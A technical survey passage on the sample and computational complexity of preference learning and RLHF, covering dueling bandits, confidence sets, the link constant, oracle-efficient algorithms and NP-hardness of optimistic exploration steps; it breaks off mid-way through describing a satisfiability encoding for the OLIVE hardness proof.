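# Computational intractability and oracle-efficient alternatives in preference learning with general reward classes

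## Learning from comparisons: the setting, the assumptions and what counts as efficient

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns what people want from comparisons instead of scores. A person picks the better of two search rankings, two robot movements or two chatbot answers. The algorithm learns from many such choices to produce outputs that people tend to prefer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a large language model trained on raw text into an assistant.

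Theorists study how many comparisons such an algorithm needs and how much computation it takes to choose them well. They have answered the first question far better. For almost any class of candidate reward functions (a reward function gives each response a number for its quality), they have designed algorithms that provably need few comparisons. But these algorithms require an optimization over all the reward functions that still fit the data, and nobody knows how to carry it out for a rich class such as neural networks. Other algorithms replace that step with a task that existing software can perform at least approximately, such as fitting a regression. Theorists call the subroutine that performs this task an oracle, and they call the algorithms that use it oracle-efficient.

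### Two actions, one verdict

The basic model is the contextual dueling bandit, which Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In every round the learner sees a context, picks two of K actions, and learns only which of the two won, not by how much, and nothing about the other actions. For a language model, the context is a prompt and an action is a complete response, so K is the number of possible responses. A guarantee that grows with K is therefore of little use without further structure.

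In the example used throughout, a user asks a chatbot how compound interest works, and there are three possible responses. Response A is a worked numerical example, B is a definition in words, and C is the formula alone.

Many tasks take more than one step. A robot moves, the world changes, the robot moves again, and a person can judge only the whole run, or trajectory. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the learner picks two policies (rules for choosing actions), runs each one, and may then ask which of the two resulting trajectories is better. This is harder than the bandit in two ways. The learner cannot directly choose which trajectories to compare, because it has to find policies that reach them, and each comparison gives only one bit of feedback on a long run of decisions. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues,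 2022) allows the judgment to depend on the trajectory as a whole, in which case the best policy may have to remember everything that has happened so far.

### From rewards to preferences, and back only sometimes

Nearly all of the theory assumes a particular curve between rewards and verdicts. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every response has a hidden reward r, and

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

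The function σ, the sigmoid, turns a difference of zero into an even chance and a large difference into near certainty. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing that the learner could observe. If A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the model gives this preference matrix:

| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
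| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

If A is preferred to B and B to C, then A's advantage over C is larger than both A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C. This holds for any rewards, so the model forces preferences to be transitive in this strong sense, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the reason for using models without a reward.

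A real population's preferences may not fit any reward function r. Suppose a third of users rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, yet across the population A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No reward function can reproduce this, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Dudík and colleagues point out more generally that a population's preferences need not be transitive even when each member's are.

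A general preference function covers such cases. For every context and pair of actions, it directly gives the probability that the first action beats the second, requiring only that the probabilities of a beating b and b beating a add up to one. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which a reward underlies these probabilities. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this relationship in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and analyse both models.

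### What regret measures

Regret adds up, over all T rounds, how far the learner's choices fell short of some benchmark. With a reward in the background the benchmark is obvious: the action a* with the highest reward. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, charge each round the average shortfall of the pair,

r(a*) − (r(a) + r(b))/2.

Showing the user A and C adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the regret. Showing A twice adds no regret but yields no information. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a learner that does this as having stopped gathering evidence and committed to one option. A learner that commits too early may show B forever, and one that never commits keeps adding regret by showing C. The usual aim is regret that grows like √T, so that the average regret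 per round shrinks towards zero.

Papers define this sum differently, which matters when comparing their bounds. Some add the two shortfalls instead of averaging them, which only doubles the figure. Others measure regret in a different unit. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one line of work uses preference probabilities to avoid a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. A probability can fall short by at most one, however bad the response, so a small regret in this unit does not by itself guarantee a small regret in rewards.

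RLHF theory often changes the objective as well, by subtracting from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Wu and colleagues prove regret of order log T for this penalized objective. This is far below √T, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the objectives differ.

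In the cyclic population, every response loses to another, so no single response is a suitable benchmark. Dudík and colleagues therefore look for a randomized choice that beats or ties every alternative, called a von Neumann winner, which always exists. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) builds on this with best-response regret. The regret in each round is the expected advantage, under the true preference function, of the strongest reply to the learner's distribution over pairs.

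If a certain win scores 1, a certain loss −1 and an even chance 0, then a 2/3 chance of winning scores 1/3. If the learner always shows A and B, the opponent replies with A, which scores 0 against A and 1/3 against B, an average of 1/6. Every fixed pair loses at least that much per round, or at least T/6 over T rounds. If the learner instead draws each response with probability 1/3, any reply wins and loses equally often, so it scores 0. The learner therefore has to randomize here. Saha and Krishnamurthy show the same thing with a cycle in which every win is certain, where a fixed pair loses 1/2 per round.

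### Realizability and the confidence set

The learner starts with a reward class, or more generally a function class F, which is the set of reward or preference functions it will search. F might contain all linear functions of some known features, or every function a given neural network can represent as its weights vary. Realizability is the assumption that the true function belongs to F.

For a class of reward functions, realizability requires both that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the true reward is in the class. For a class of preference functions, it requires only that the true preference function is in the class, and such a class can include cyclic preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee that best-response regret grows more slowly than T, but this does not show that the assumption holds in practice.

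Given realizability, the learner can discard candidates as data come in. Those that remain form the confidence set, also known as the version space. There are two common ways to define this set.

Chen and colleagues use squared error. They code each verdict as 0 or 1, find the function f̂ in the class that fits the verdicts best by least squares, and keep every f whose predictions stay close to those of f̂ on the pairs compared so far:

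Σ (f(past pair) − f̂(past pair))² ≤ β.

The likelihood form starts from the log-loss L(f), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to the verdicts actually observed. The best-fitting f̂ is the one under which those verdicts were most probable, and the set keeps everything nearly as good:

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + β.

In both forms, the slack β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function always stays in the confidence set. For a finite class, *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) gives β = log(|F|/δ) for the likelihood form. Infinite classes require a similar quantity, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely.

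With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, β is about 16.8. If A wins 73 of 100 user comparisons with B, a candidate that rates the two responses as equal has a log-loss about 11 units above the best possible fit. This excess is below β, so the candidate is kept. After 200 comparisons with the same share of wins, the excess is 22 and the candidate is ruled out. Because β grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, it stays manageable for large classes. Going from a million candidates to a trillion raises it only to about 30.6.

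The two forms differ when predictions are close to certain. Moving a prediction from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the squared difference by only about 0.0001. Under log-loss, the loss from an upset is 4.6 if the prediction was 0.99 and 9.2 if it was 0.9999. An optimistic algorithm acts on the most favourable function in whichever set it has built, and finding that function is the hard step.

### The link constant

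Comparisons between responses of very different quality tell the learner little, because everybody already knows who will win. The link constant κ puts a figure on this. It is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the reward differences that can occur, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope has a simple form, σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which gives

1/σ′(x) = e^x + 2 + e^(−x).

| Reward difference x | Chance that the better response wins | 1/σ′(x) |
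|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | about 5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |

When the rewards of two responses differ by 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Raising the difference to 10.1 lowers that probability by about four millionths. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10, and in general rewards between −B and B give a κ of roughly e^(2B).

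In the earlier confidence set, with β at 16.8, it takes about 150 comparisons on average to rule out a candidate that puts the gap between two responses at 0 when the truth is 1, but about 500,000 to rule out one that puts it at 9 when the truth is 10. Two reward functions can give very different sizes for a gap and still predict almost the same verdicts, an effect that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

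Recent bounds suggest that the learner mostly does not need to resolve such gaps. Ben Yahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, both writing in September 2026, remove κ from the regret term that grows with √T. Several earlier analyses of linear rewards gave regret of order κd√T, where d is the number of features, so a κ of 22,000 multiplied the whole guarantee. κ can be removed from this term because a learner that is doing well compares two nearly optimal responses, whose rewards are nearly equal, and there 1/σ′ is close to 4. Saturated comparisons occur mostly in the early rounds.

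The factor κ still appears in an added term that hardly grows with T but can be enormous. In the linear case, this term is κd³ for Ben Yahmed and colleagues and roughly κ²B²d² for Zhang and colleagues. With ten features, rewards between −5 and 5, and all hidden constants set to one, the added term alone exceeds the maximum possible regret for about the first 2 million rounds in the first bound and about the first 60 billion in the second. These are upper bounds and real performance may be much better, but at realistic sample sizes the theorems do not rule out a large effect from κ.

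### Three costs

"Efficient" can mean using few comparisons, which people are paid to provide, making few calls to an oracle, or having a short total running time. Regret and sample complexity (the number of comparisons needed to find a good enough action) both measure efficiency in the first sense, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues define sample complexity solely as a count of comparisons.

As the reward class grows, running time can increase much faster than the number of comparisons needed. A toy neural network with 1,000 weights, each limited to two values, gives a class with 2^1000 members. Regret bounds depend on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 693, but an algorithm that checks the candidates one at a time could need 2^1000 checks, too many to ever finish.

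"Provably efficient" in a paper's title often refers only to the number of comparisons, not to computation. The full title of *Human-in-the-loop* includes "Provably Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning", and its theorem bounds regret by a multiple of √T for general classes, but Chen and colleagues call the algorithm "computationally inefficient" in their conclusion. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is a milder case because its method saves computation by avoiding confidence sets. Its guarantees also concern regret and sample complexity, however, and each round still assumes an exact likelihood fit over the whole class and an optimal policy for the fitted model.

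An oracle-efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time when each call to the oracle counts as one step. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm adds only a polynomial in K to the running time of its regression oracle. The number of calls varies widely between algorithms. For ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner sees a score, *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) lists methods that need on the order of T^(3/2), T and log T calls over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is a billion, a million and about 20 calls, ignoring constants.

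The later arguments turn on which oracle an algorithm needs. There are six main kinds:

| Oracle | What it receives | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Online regression | Examples one at a time, in any order, even one chosen by an adversary; it must predict before it sees each answer | Total squared error close to that of the best function in the class |
| Offline regression | A batch of independent examples | A function with small expected squared error on new examples of the same kind |
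| Likelihood | The comparisons collected so far | The function in the class that makes them most probable |
| Policy optimization over a policy class | A list of contexts, with a reward for every action in each | The policy in the class with the highest total reward |
| RL | A reward function, a tolerance and a permitted chance of failure | A policy within the tolerance of the best possible, except with that chance |
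| Sampling from a model | A prompt and a model | A response drawn from the model's own distribution |

Some of these oracles are much easier to implement than others. Offline regression is a routine machine learning task. Online regression is harder because the examples may come from an adversary, and Simchi-Levi and Xu observe that optimal and efficient methods for it exist only for specific classes. They also note that policy optimization typically involves NP-hard problems even for simple policy classes, so an oracle-efficient algorithm can still have no fast implementation. Fitting the likelihood is easy when rewards are linear in known features, because it then amounts to logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves. For a neural network the problem is not convex, and gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the best fit. For the RL oracle, Schlaginhaufen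 and colleagues cite algorithms that provably meet the definition when the states are few enough to list or the dynamics are linear. In larger problems, practitioners use methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient-based algorithm that often works well but has no such guarantee.

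## The case for optimism over confidence sets

A learner that needs a billion comparisons is impractical however fast it computes, because people have to supply them all. This is the main reason to work out how many comparisons a problem requires before looking for a fast way to choose them. Some problems require too much feedback for any learner to be practical. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. The learner sees a fixed set of past attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. Their theorem implies that for some 30-step tasks no learner, however much computation it uses, can guarantee an expected success rate within 1/8 of the best from fewer than 2^28 (about 268 million) attempts.

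Optimism over confidence sets has produced guarantees that few comparisons suffice, even for very broad reward classes. Algorithm designers can then look for a procedure that needs less computation and keeps the same guarantee. Chen and colleagues, for example, proved a regret bound in 2022 and left a fast algorithm as an open problem.

### Preference-based optimistic planning

Their algorithm, preference-based optimistic planning (PbOP), handles tasks with many steps and does not assume that a reward exists. It searches a class of preference functions over pairs of trajectories and a class of transition models, which predict how the environment responds to each action. It does assume that some policy beats or ties every other, which fails in the cyclic population described earlier unless policies may randomize. In each episode PbOP does the following:

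1. It fits the preference function to the past verdicts by least squares, and fits the transition model in the same way. With no rewards to predict, the transition regression needs some other target, so PbOP uses whichever function of the next state the surviving models disagree about most.
2. It builds a confidence set around each fit. The width of the preference set at a pair of trajectories is the largest gap between the win probabilities that two surviving functions give, and PbOP uses this width as a bonus. The transition set yields a similar bonus for each trajectory.
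3. It keeps every policy that could still be the best. A policy stays if, against every other policy, its estimated chance of winning plus the bonuses comes to at least 1/2.
4. From the policies that remain, it runs the pair with the largest expected bonus and asks which of the two trajectories is better.

The optimism lies in the rule for keeping policies, which gives each one the benefit of every remaining doubt. In the compound-interest example there are no transitions to learn, and a policy is simply a response. Suppose the data so far give these figures:

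| Pair | Estimated chance that the first wins | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A against C | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B against C | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Even with its bonus, B reaches only 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 against A, which is below 0.5, so PbOP eliminates B. C remains a candidate, with 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 against A and 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 against B, so PbOP shows the user A and C. The pair B and C is more uncertain, but PbOP does not show it because B can no longer be the best. If the estimates hold and the width for A and C falls below 0.30, PbOP eliminates C too, and from then on it shows A twice and adds no regret.

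Over T episodes of H steps each, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability

regret ≤ Õ( √(d_trans · H · T · log N_trans) + √(d_pref · T · log N_pref) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. N is the covering number, the count of functions needed to approximate every member of a class closely, and d is the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at every point, two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier inputs still disagree on the next one. The number of states and the number of actions do not appear in the bound, so it can apply where both are astronomically large.

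With d features and a linear preference function, the eluder dimension is about d, and the preference term grows like d√T. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the linear case no algorithm, whatever its running time, can improve on their bound by more than logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the transition term.

The regret bound is worse with a sigmoid, because Chen and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension then carries a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. For reward differences up to 10, r is about 5,500 and r² is about 30 million. Chen and colleagues measure regret in preference probabilities, so each episode can add at most 1. With ten features and hidden constants set to one, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret for at least the first 300 million episodes. The September 2026 bandit bounds address this weakness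 by removing κ from the √T term.

### Why the regret stays small

Most later papers reuse the logic of this proof, outlined here for the case where the transitions are known and only the preference function is uncertain. If the true function lies in the confidence set, as it does with high probability, PbOP never discards the best policy π*, because π* has a true chance of at least 1/2 of beating any rival, and the estimate plus the width is at least as large as that true chance.

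Any policy π that PbOP keeps has passed the test against π*, so its estimated chance of beating π* falls short of 1/2 by at most the width at the pair (π, π*). The estimate may be off by up to the same width, so the true shortfall is at most twice that width. PbOP had kept both π and π*, so it could have played (π, π*). Since it played the widest pair available, the width at the pair it played is at least as large. Adding the shortfalls of the two policies it played shows that the regret of the episode is at most four times the width at that pair. An episode can therefore have large regret only when the surviving functions differ widely in their predictions of the verdict, and in that case the verdict is informative.

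Playing a pair repeatedly forces the width there to shrink. If PbOP plays the same pair n times, every surviving function f satisfies n(f − f̂)² ≤ β at that pair. Two surviving functions therefore differ there by at most 2√(β/n), and the widths over the n episodes sum to at most 4√(βn). With d unrelated pairs, the total over T episodes is largest when the learner plays each pair equally often, which gives 4√(βdT). In a general class the pairs are related, and the eluder dimension replaces d. Since β is proportional to log N_pref, apart from smaller terms, this gives the preference term of the regret bound.

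The rate is good, but the constants are large. Chen and colleagues set β to 8 log(2TN/δ). With a million candidate functions, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, β is about 251, and PbOP needs about 100,000 plays of one pair to guarantee a width of 0.1 for that pair. A pollster would want about 400 answers to a single question for the same precision. Part of the difference arises because PbOP's guarantee covers every candidate function and every episode at once.

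### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Often the comparisons have already been collected and the learner cannot ask for more. Trying the response that might be best is then a gamble with no chance to learn from the result. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reverse the principle. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, builds the likelihood form of the confidence set and returns the policy

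π̂ = argmax over π of min over surviving r of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ).

FREEHAND picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across the reward functions in the confidence set. A policy's score under a reward function is its expected reward minus the average reward of a reference distribution, usually one of the two that generated the dataset's trajectories. The score subtracts this average because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

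Suppose the data compare A with B many times but rarely include C, and two reward functions remain in the confidence set. Both give A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, but one gives C a reward of 0 and the other gives it 4. Measured relative to B's reward, A's worst score is 1 and C's is −1, so FREEHAND chooses A. An optimistic learner would try C, because its best score is 3, and would learn from the result which reward function is right about C.

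For n comparisons, Zhan and colleagues bound the shortfall against any target policy by a constant times

C · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n).

The coefficient C measures coverage by comparing how wrong a reward function can be about the target policy with how wrong it is on the data. Because of pessimism, the dataset needs to cover only the target, not every policy. If the target is the reference distribution, C is zero, so with high probability the returned policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the data. The link constant κ again makes the data requirement large, because the number of comparisons grows with κ², which is about 485 million for rewards between 0 and 10.

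Coverage of whole trajectories can also be very demanding. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data-collection policy to take the right action at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 at every step but 2^20, over a million, for the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues prove that in their setting good coverage at each step is not enough. Under different assumptions, Ren and Xie obtain a bound of order H²√(C_step/n), up to constants of the comparison model, where C_step is the largest ratio at any single step. They draw both trajectories of a pair independently from one policy whose actions depend only on the current state, while Zhan and colleagues let the two trajectories come from different distributions. Developers who generate both responses with the same model are closer to Ren and Xie's setting.

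### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Many developers have a pool of prompts and responses and a limited budget for labels. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, select from such a pool by uncertainty alone. For linear rewards, the uncertainty of a pair has a formula:

b = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where z is the difference between the two responses' features and H is a matrix that accumulates the information from past comparisons. In each round their algorithm, APO, queries the prompt and pair with the largest b. After T queries, the shortfall on the worst prompt is of order 1/√T.

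Random selection of prompts can fail, as in a construction where all prompts but one have the same feature difference. With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and every label goes the same way. The fitted reward function then picks the wrong response to the odd prompt, losing 13.8 in reward, but the average loss over the million prompts is only about 0.000014. The result therefore matters mainly to developers who worry about rare failures rather than average quality.

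In 2024 Das and colleagues tested a batched version with GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, and with both models its outputs beat those from random selection 60 to 40. They had built the Gemma training set so that random selection would probably do poorly. Their main analysis assumes a known set of features. A general reward class usually has no formula for b, and the natural replacement is the width of the confidence set.

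*OPRIDE* (2026) builds a likelihood confidence set for a general class of return functions, which score whole trajectories. The method starts with recorded trajectories and collects preference labels through queries. It keeps the policies that look good under pessimistic values, then queries the pair on which the return functions in the confidence set disagree most. In effect, it combines FREEHAND's pessimism with PbOP's rule for choosing pairs.

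### General-class bounds from 2025 and 2026

Bounds based on the eluder dimension are useful only when that dimension is small, as it is for linear functions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with coverability, a property of the environment. Coverability is the smallest number C for which some fixed distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. Finding a policy within ε of the best then takes on the order of C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d is the logarithm of the covering number. The bound is the same for preferences as for numerical scores, apart from logarithmic factors and constants of the comparison model.

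This replaces the restriction on rewards with one on the environment. If there is a single prompt and the learner may choose any of K responses, the best distribution gives each response probability 1/K, so coverability equals K. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is vacuous unless the policies are restricted.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that some such condition is unavoidable. They construct two-step tasks with known transitions in which a learner that sees the reward of each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is now the number of features, while a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number exponential in d. They describe comparisons as even weaker feedback.

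*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives a √T regret bound for general classes, using an algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning. Its complexity measure, the dual episodic eluder dimension, accounts for feedback that is comparative and covers whole trajectories. In linear problems this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is of order dH√T times the larger of H^(3/2) and a problem-dependent constant. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. The exponential example shows how much this conclusion depends on the complexity measure being small.

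All of these bounds assume that every verdict comes from the same preference function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) drops that assumption. In every episode, M sources, such as annotators or reward models, each compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's win probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all T episodes. The regret is then of order √(T/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

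With 10,000 episodes, 25 sources and ω = 20, that comes to about 40, ignoring constants. Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can raise this to order ω√T, or 2,000. However, ω = 20 is a tight budget. A source that is off by five percentage points in every episode has ω = 500, and its ω grows in proportion to T.

### The line that nobody can run

In the theorems above, "efficient" refers to comparisons, episodes or regret, and never to running time. The computational difficulty is concentrated in a few steps:

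| Algorithm | What the guarantee counts | Step with no known efficient implementation for general classes | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP | Regret | Line 9, and line 10, which depends on it | Testing every policy against every other, then finding the most uncertain pair |
| FREEHAND | Comparisons | Line 4 | The policy with the best worst-case score over all surviving rewards |
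| Outcome-based exploration (Chen, Jia and colleagues) | Episodes | Line 2 | Jointly maximizing over value and reward functions an expression that contains a minimization |
| OPAC (Ren and Xie) | Recorded trajectories | The pessimistic evaluation that opens each round | Jointly minimizing over value and reward functions an expression that contains a maximization |

The table omits APO with linear rewards because APO can evaluate its formula for every pair in a finite pool. Shi and colleagues' method also plans optimistically over a confidence set, and *OPRIDE* searches for the policies on which the remaining functions disagree most, so both require the same kind of search.

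Line 9 of PbOP is intractable even for tiny problems because it searches over policies that can depend on the whole history. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are 168,421 possible histories and so 2^168,421 deterministic policies. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, whose *Dueling RL* (2021) inspired PbOP's policy set, note that the number of policies is super-exponential but show that the logarithm of the relevant covering number is only polynomial. This keeps the number of comparisons small but gives no way to search the set. Line 6, which computes the widths, is also hard for rich classes, since it must find the two surviving functions that differ most at a given pair.

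*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) converts algorithms for numerical rewards into algorithms for preferences, with no statistical overhead and little computational overhead relative to the original algorithm. When the states are few enough to list, the original algorithm is fast. For trajectory-based preferences with general models, the computational problem remains because the conversion starts from OMLE, which searches optimistically over a likelihood confidence set.

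Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner can fail completely if it takes the shortcut of fitting a reward model first and then being optimistic only about the values computed from it. The learner may get stuck collecting uninformative data, and then no number of episodes is enough. Line 2 of their algorithm therefore has to choose the reward and the values together.

They do find a simpler step for deterministic environments, where an action always leads to the same next state. Writing text one token at a time qualifies, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. For numerical scores, the inner minimization then disappears, and the remaining step is to maximize the weighted value of the starting state minus a squared error on past outcomes. For FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues suggest a trainable version that turns the confidence set into a penalty. With a neural network,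 both methods still require finding the global optimum of a non-convex problem.

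## Why the optimistic step is hard to compute

Researchers call these steps intractable in three senses. They have proved that some steps are NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance of one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP, still unproved). Researchers have also proved that a given set of oracles is not enough to run one well-known algorithm. Often, though, "intractable" means only that nobody has found a fast method, as is the case for PbOP with a neural network.

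A hard step in one algorithm does not mean the learning problem itself is hard, because a different algorithm may avoid the step. Showing that the problem is hard for every algorithm requires a separate proof, and such proofs are rarer.

### Linear rewards: an easy search inside a hard one

Suppose the reward is linear in d known features. Each policy π then has a vector φ(π) of expected features, and its value under weights θ is θᵀφ(π). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep every θ that lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂:

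(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where V = λI + Σ xxᵀ.

Each x is the difference in features between two trajectories a person has compared, and λ is a positive constant that makes V invertible. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the comparisons cover and wide in the others.

An optimistic learner looks for the policy with the largest possible advantage over a comparison policy π′, typically the one from the previous round. Fix a policy π and let z = φ(π) − φ(π′). Every θ in the ellipsoid has the form θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)u, where u has length at most 1. The advantage of π under θ is therefore θ̂ᵀz + βuᵀV^(−1/2)z. This is largest when u points in the same direction as V^(−1/2)z, which gives

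max over θ of θᵀz = θ̂ᵀz + β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

A formula that takes about d² operations replaces the search over infinitely many reward functions. The algorithm must still search for the policy that maximizes estimated value plus β times a norm. The norm measures uncertainty in the same way as the bonus b in APO.

Without the norm, the optimistic step would be ordinary planning. A policy's occupancy measure records how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. When the states are few enough to list and the dynamics are known, the possible occupancy measures form a convex set with flat faces. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it is maximized at a corner of this set, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Dynamic programming can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this takes on the order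 of 1,000 operations.

Dynamic programming does not work here because the norm depends on totals over the whole trajectory and does not split into one term per step. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) explains this for a learner that sees one numerical score per trajectory. Checking every deterministic policy is infeasible even in this small problem, because there are 2^50 of them, about a quadrillion. Hill climbing from a starting policy is also unreliable, because the norm is convex, and a convex function can have a separate local peak at each of many corners.

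An app might assemble its explanation of compound interest from 30 independent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include the formula, each coded as x_i = +1 or −1. If only the estimated reward matters, the learner can choose each x_i by the sign of its weight, which takes 30 comparisons. But the squared norm contains a term for every pair of decisions, 435 in all, so the best answer to one decision depends on the answers to the others. An exhaustive search has to check 2^30, about 1.07 billion, policies. At a million policies per second, this takes 18 minutes, and the learner has to repeat it every round. With 60 decisions, the same computer needs about 36,000 years.

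Three decisions, each about whether to include one element in an explanation, are enough to show the coupling. Suppose the estimated weights are all zero, λ is 1, and the only data are two comparisons of an explanation with all three elements against one with none. Let π′ make every decision by a coin flip, so that its average features are zero. The norm is then 0.35 for the two policies that include all three elements or none, and 1.64 for the six that include only one or two. Including the first element therefore raises the norm if the other two are both left out and lowers it if they are both included.

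With more decisions, these pulls can conflict. Suppose each past comparison switched two decisions from no to yes together and left the rest unchanged. If λ is large enough, the policy with the largest norm sets one decision to yes and the other to no in as many of those pairs as possible. Finding that policy is equivalent to max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

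Efroni and colleagues argue from the general fact that maximizing a convex function is NP-hard, but the problem could still be easy in the special case of occupancy measures. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, prove hardness for specific shapes, including the d-dimensional cube. The 30 decisions produce such a cube, with no randomness in the environment and nothing unknown about its dynamics. The proof also shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a certain fixed percentage of the maximum.

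An approximate solution to the optimistic step can invalidate the regret bound. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes consider a learner with two actions, whose true rewards are 1 and 0.99. Once the data show that rewards are positive, the worse action always comes within 1% of the optimistic maximum, so a solver with a 1% tolerance may return it in every round. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the regret can reach about 10,000, whereas √T is 1,000. To keep the √T rate, the tolerance has to shrink like 1/√T, which here means 0.1%.

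Pessimism is much easier to compute in the linear case. The least favourable weights in the same ellipsoid give the objective θ̂ᵀz − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is concave because it subtracts a convex norm from a linear function. Every local maximum is therefore global, and with known dynamics and few states, standard convex solvers can maximize the objective over occupancy measures. For linear rewards, the difficulty thus comes from seeking uncertainty.

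### OLIVE and the limits of oracles

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the optimistic step in OLIVE, an algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, does not reduce to tasks that existing software handles well. Such a reduction might have made the algorithm practical even if the step is NP-hard. OLIVE is meant for environments in which a small number of hidden states generate the images or other rich observations that the learner sees. In each round, it considers pairs made up of a policy and a value function, which predicts future reward. It picks the pair with the highest predicted return among those consistent with past data. A pair is consistent if, on average over each past dataset, the value predicted at one step equals the reward received plus the value predicted at the next.

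Dann and colleagues allow three oracles. The first finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples, the second solves linear programs over value functions, and the third fits value functions by least squares. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, OLIVE cannot run using only polynomially many basic operations and calls to these oracles.

The proof uses problems with few enough states to list. All three oracles are fast there; least squares, for example, only has to average the outcomes in each state. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls, its total running time would be polynomial as well. But Dann and colleagues show that OLIVE's optimization is NP-hard even in these small problems, by encoding satisfiability puzzles in them. In such a puzzle, every clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the task is to set the variables so that every clause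 has at least one condition that holds. The encoding works as follows:

1. Each variable has two end states, one for true and one for false. The data show only that their values add up to 1.
2. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each way of satisfying the clause. An action leads at random to one of the three end states that match it.
3. From the start, an action called "solve" leads to a random clause.

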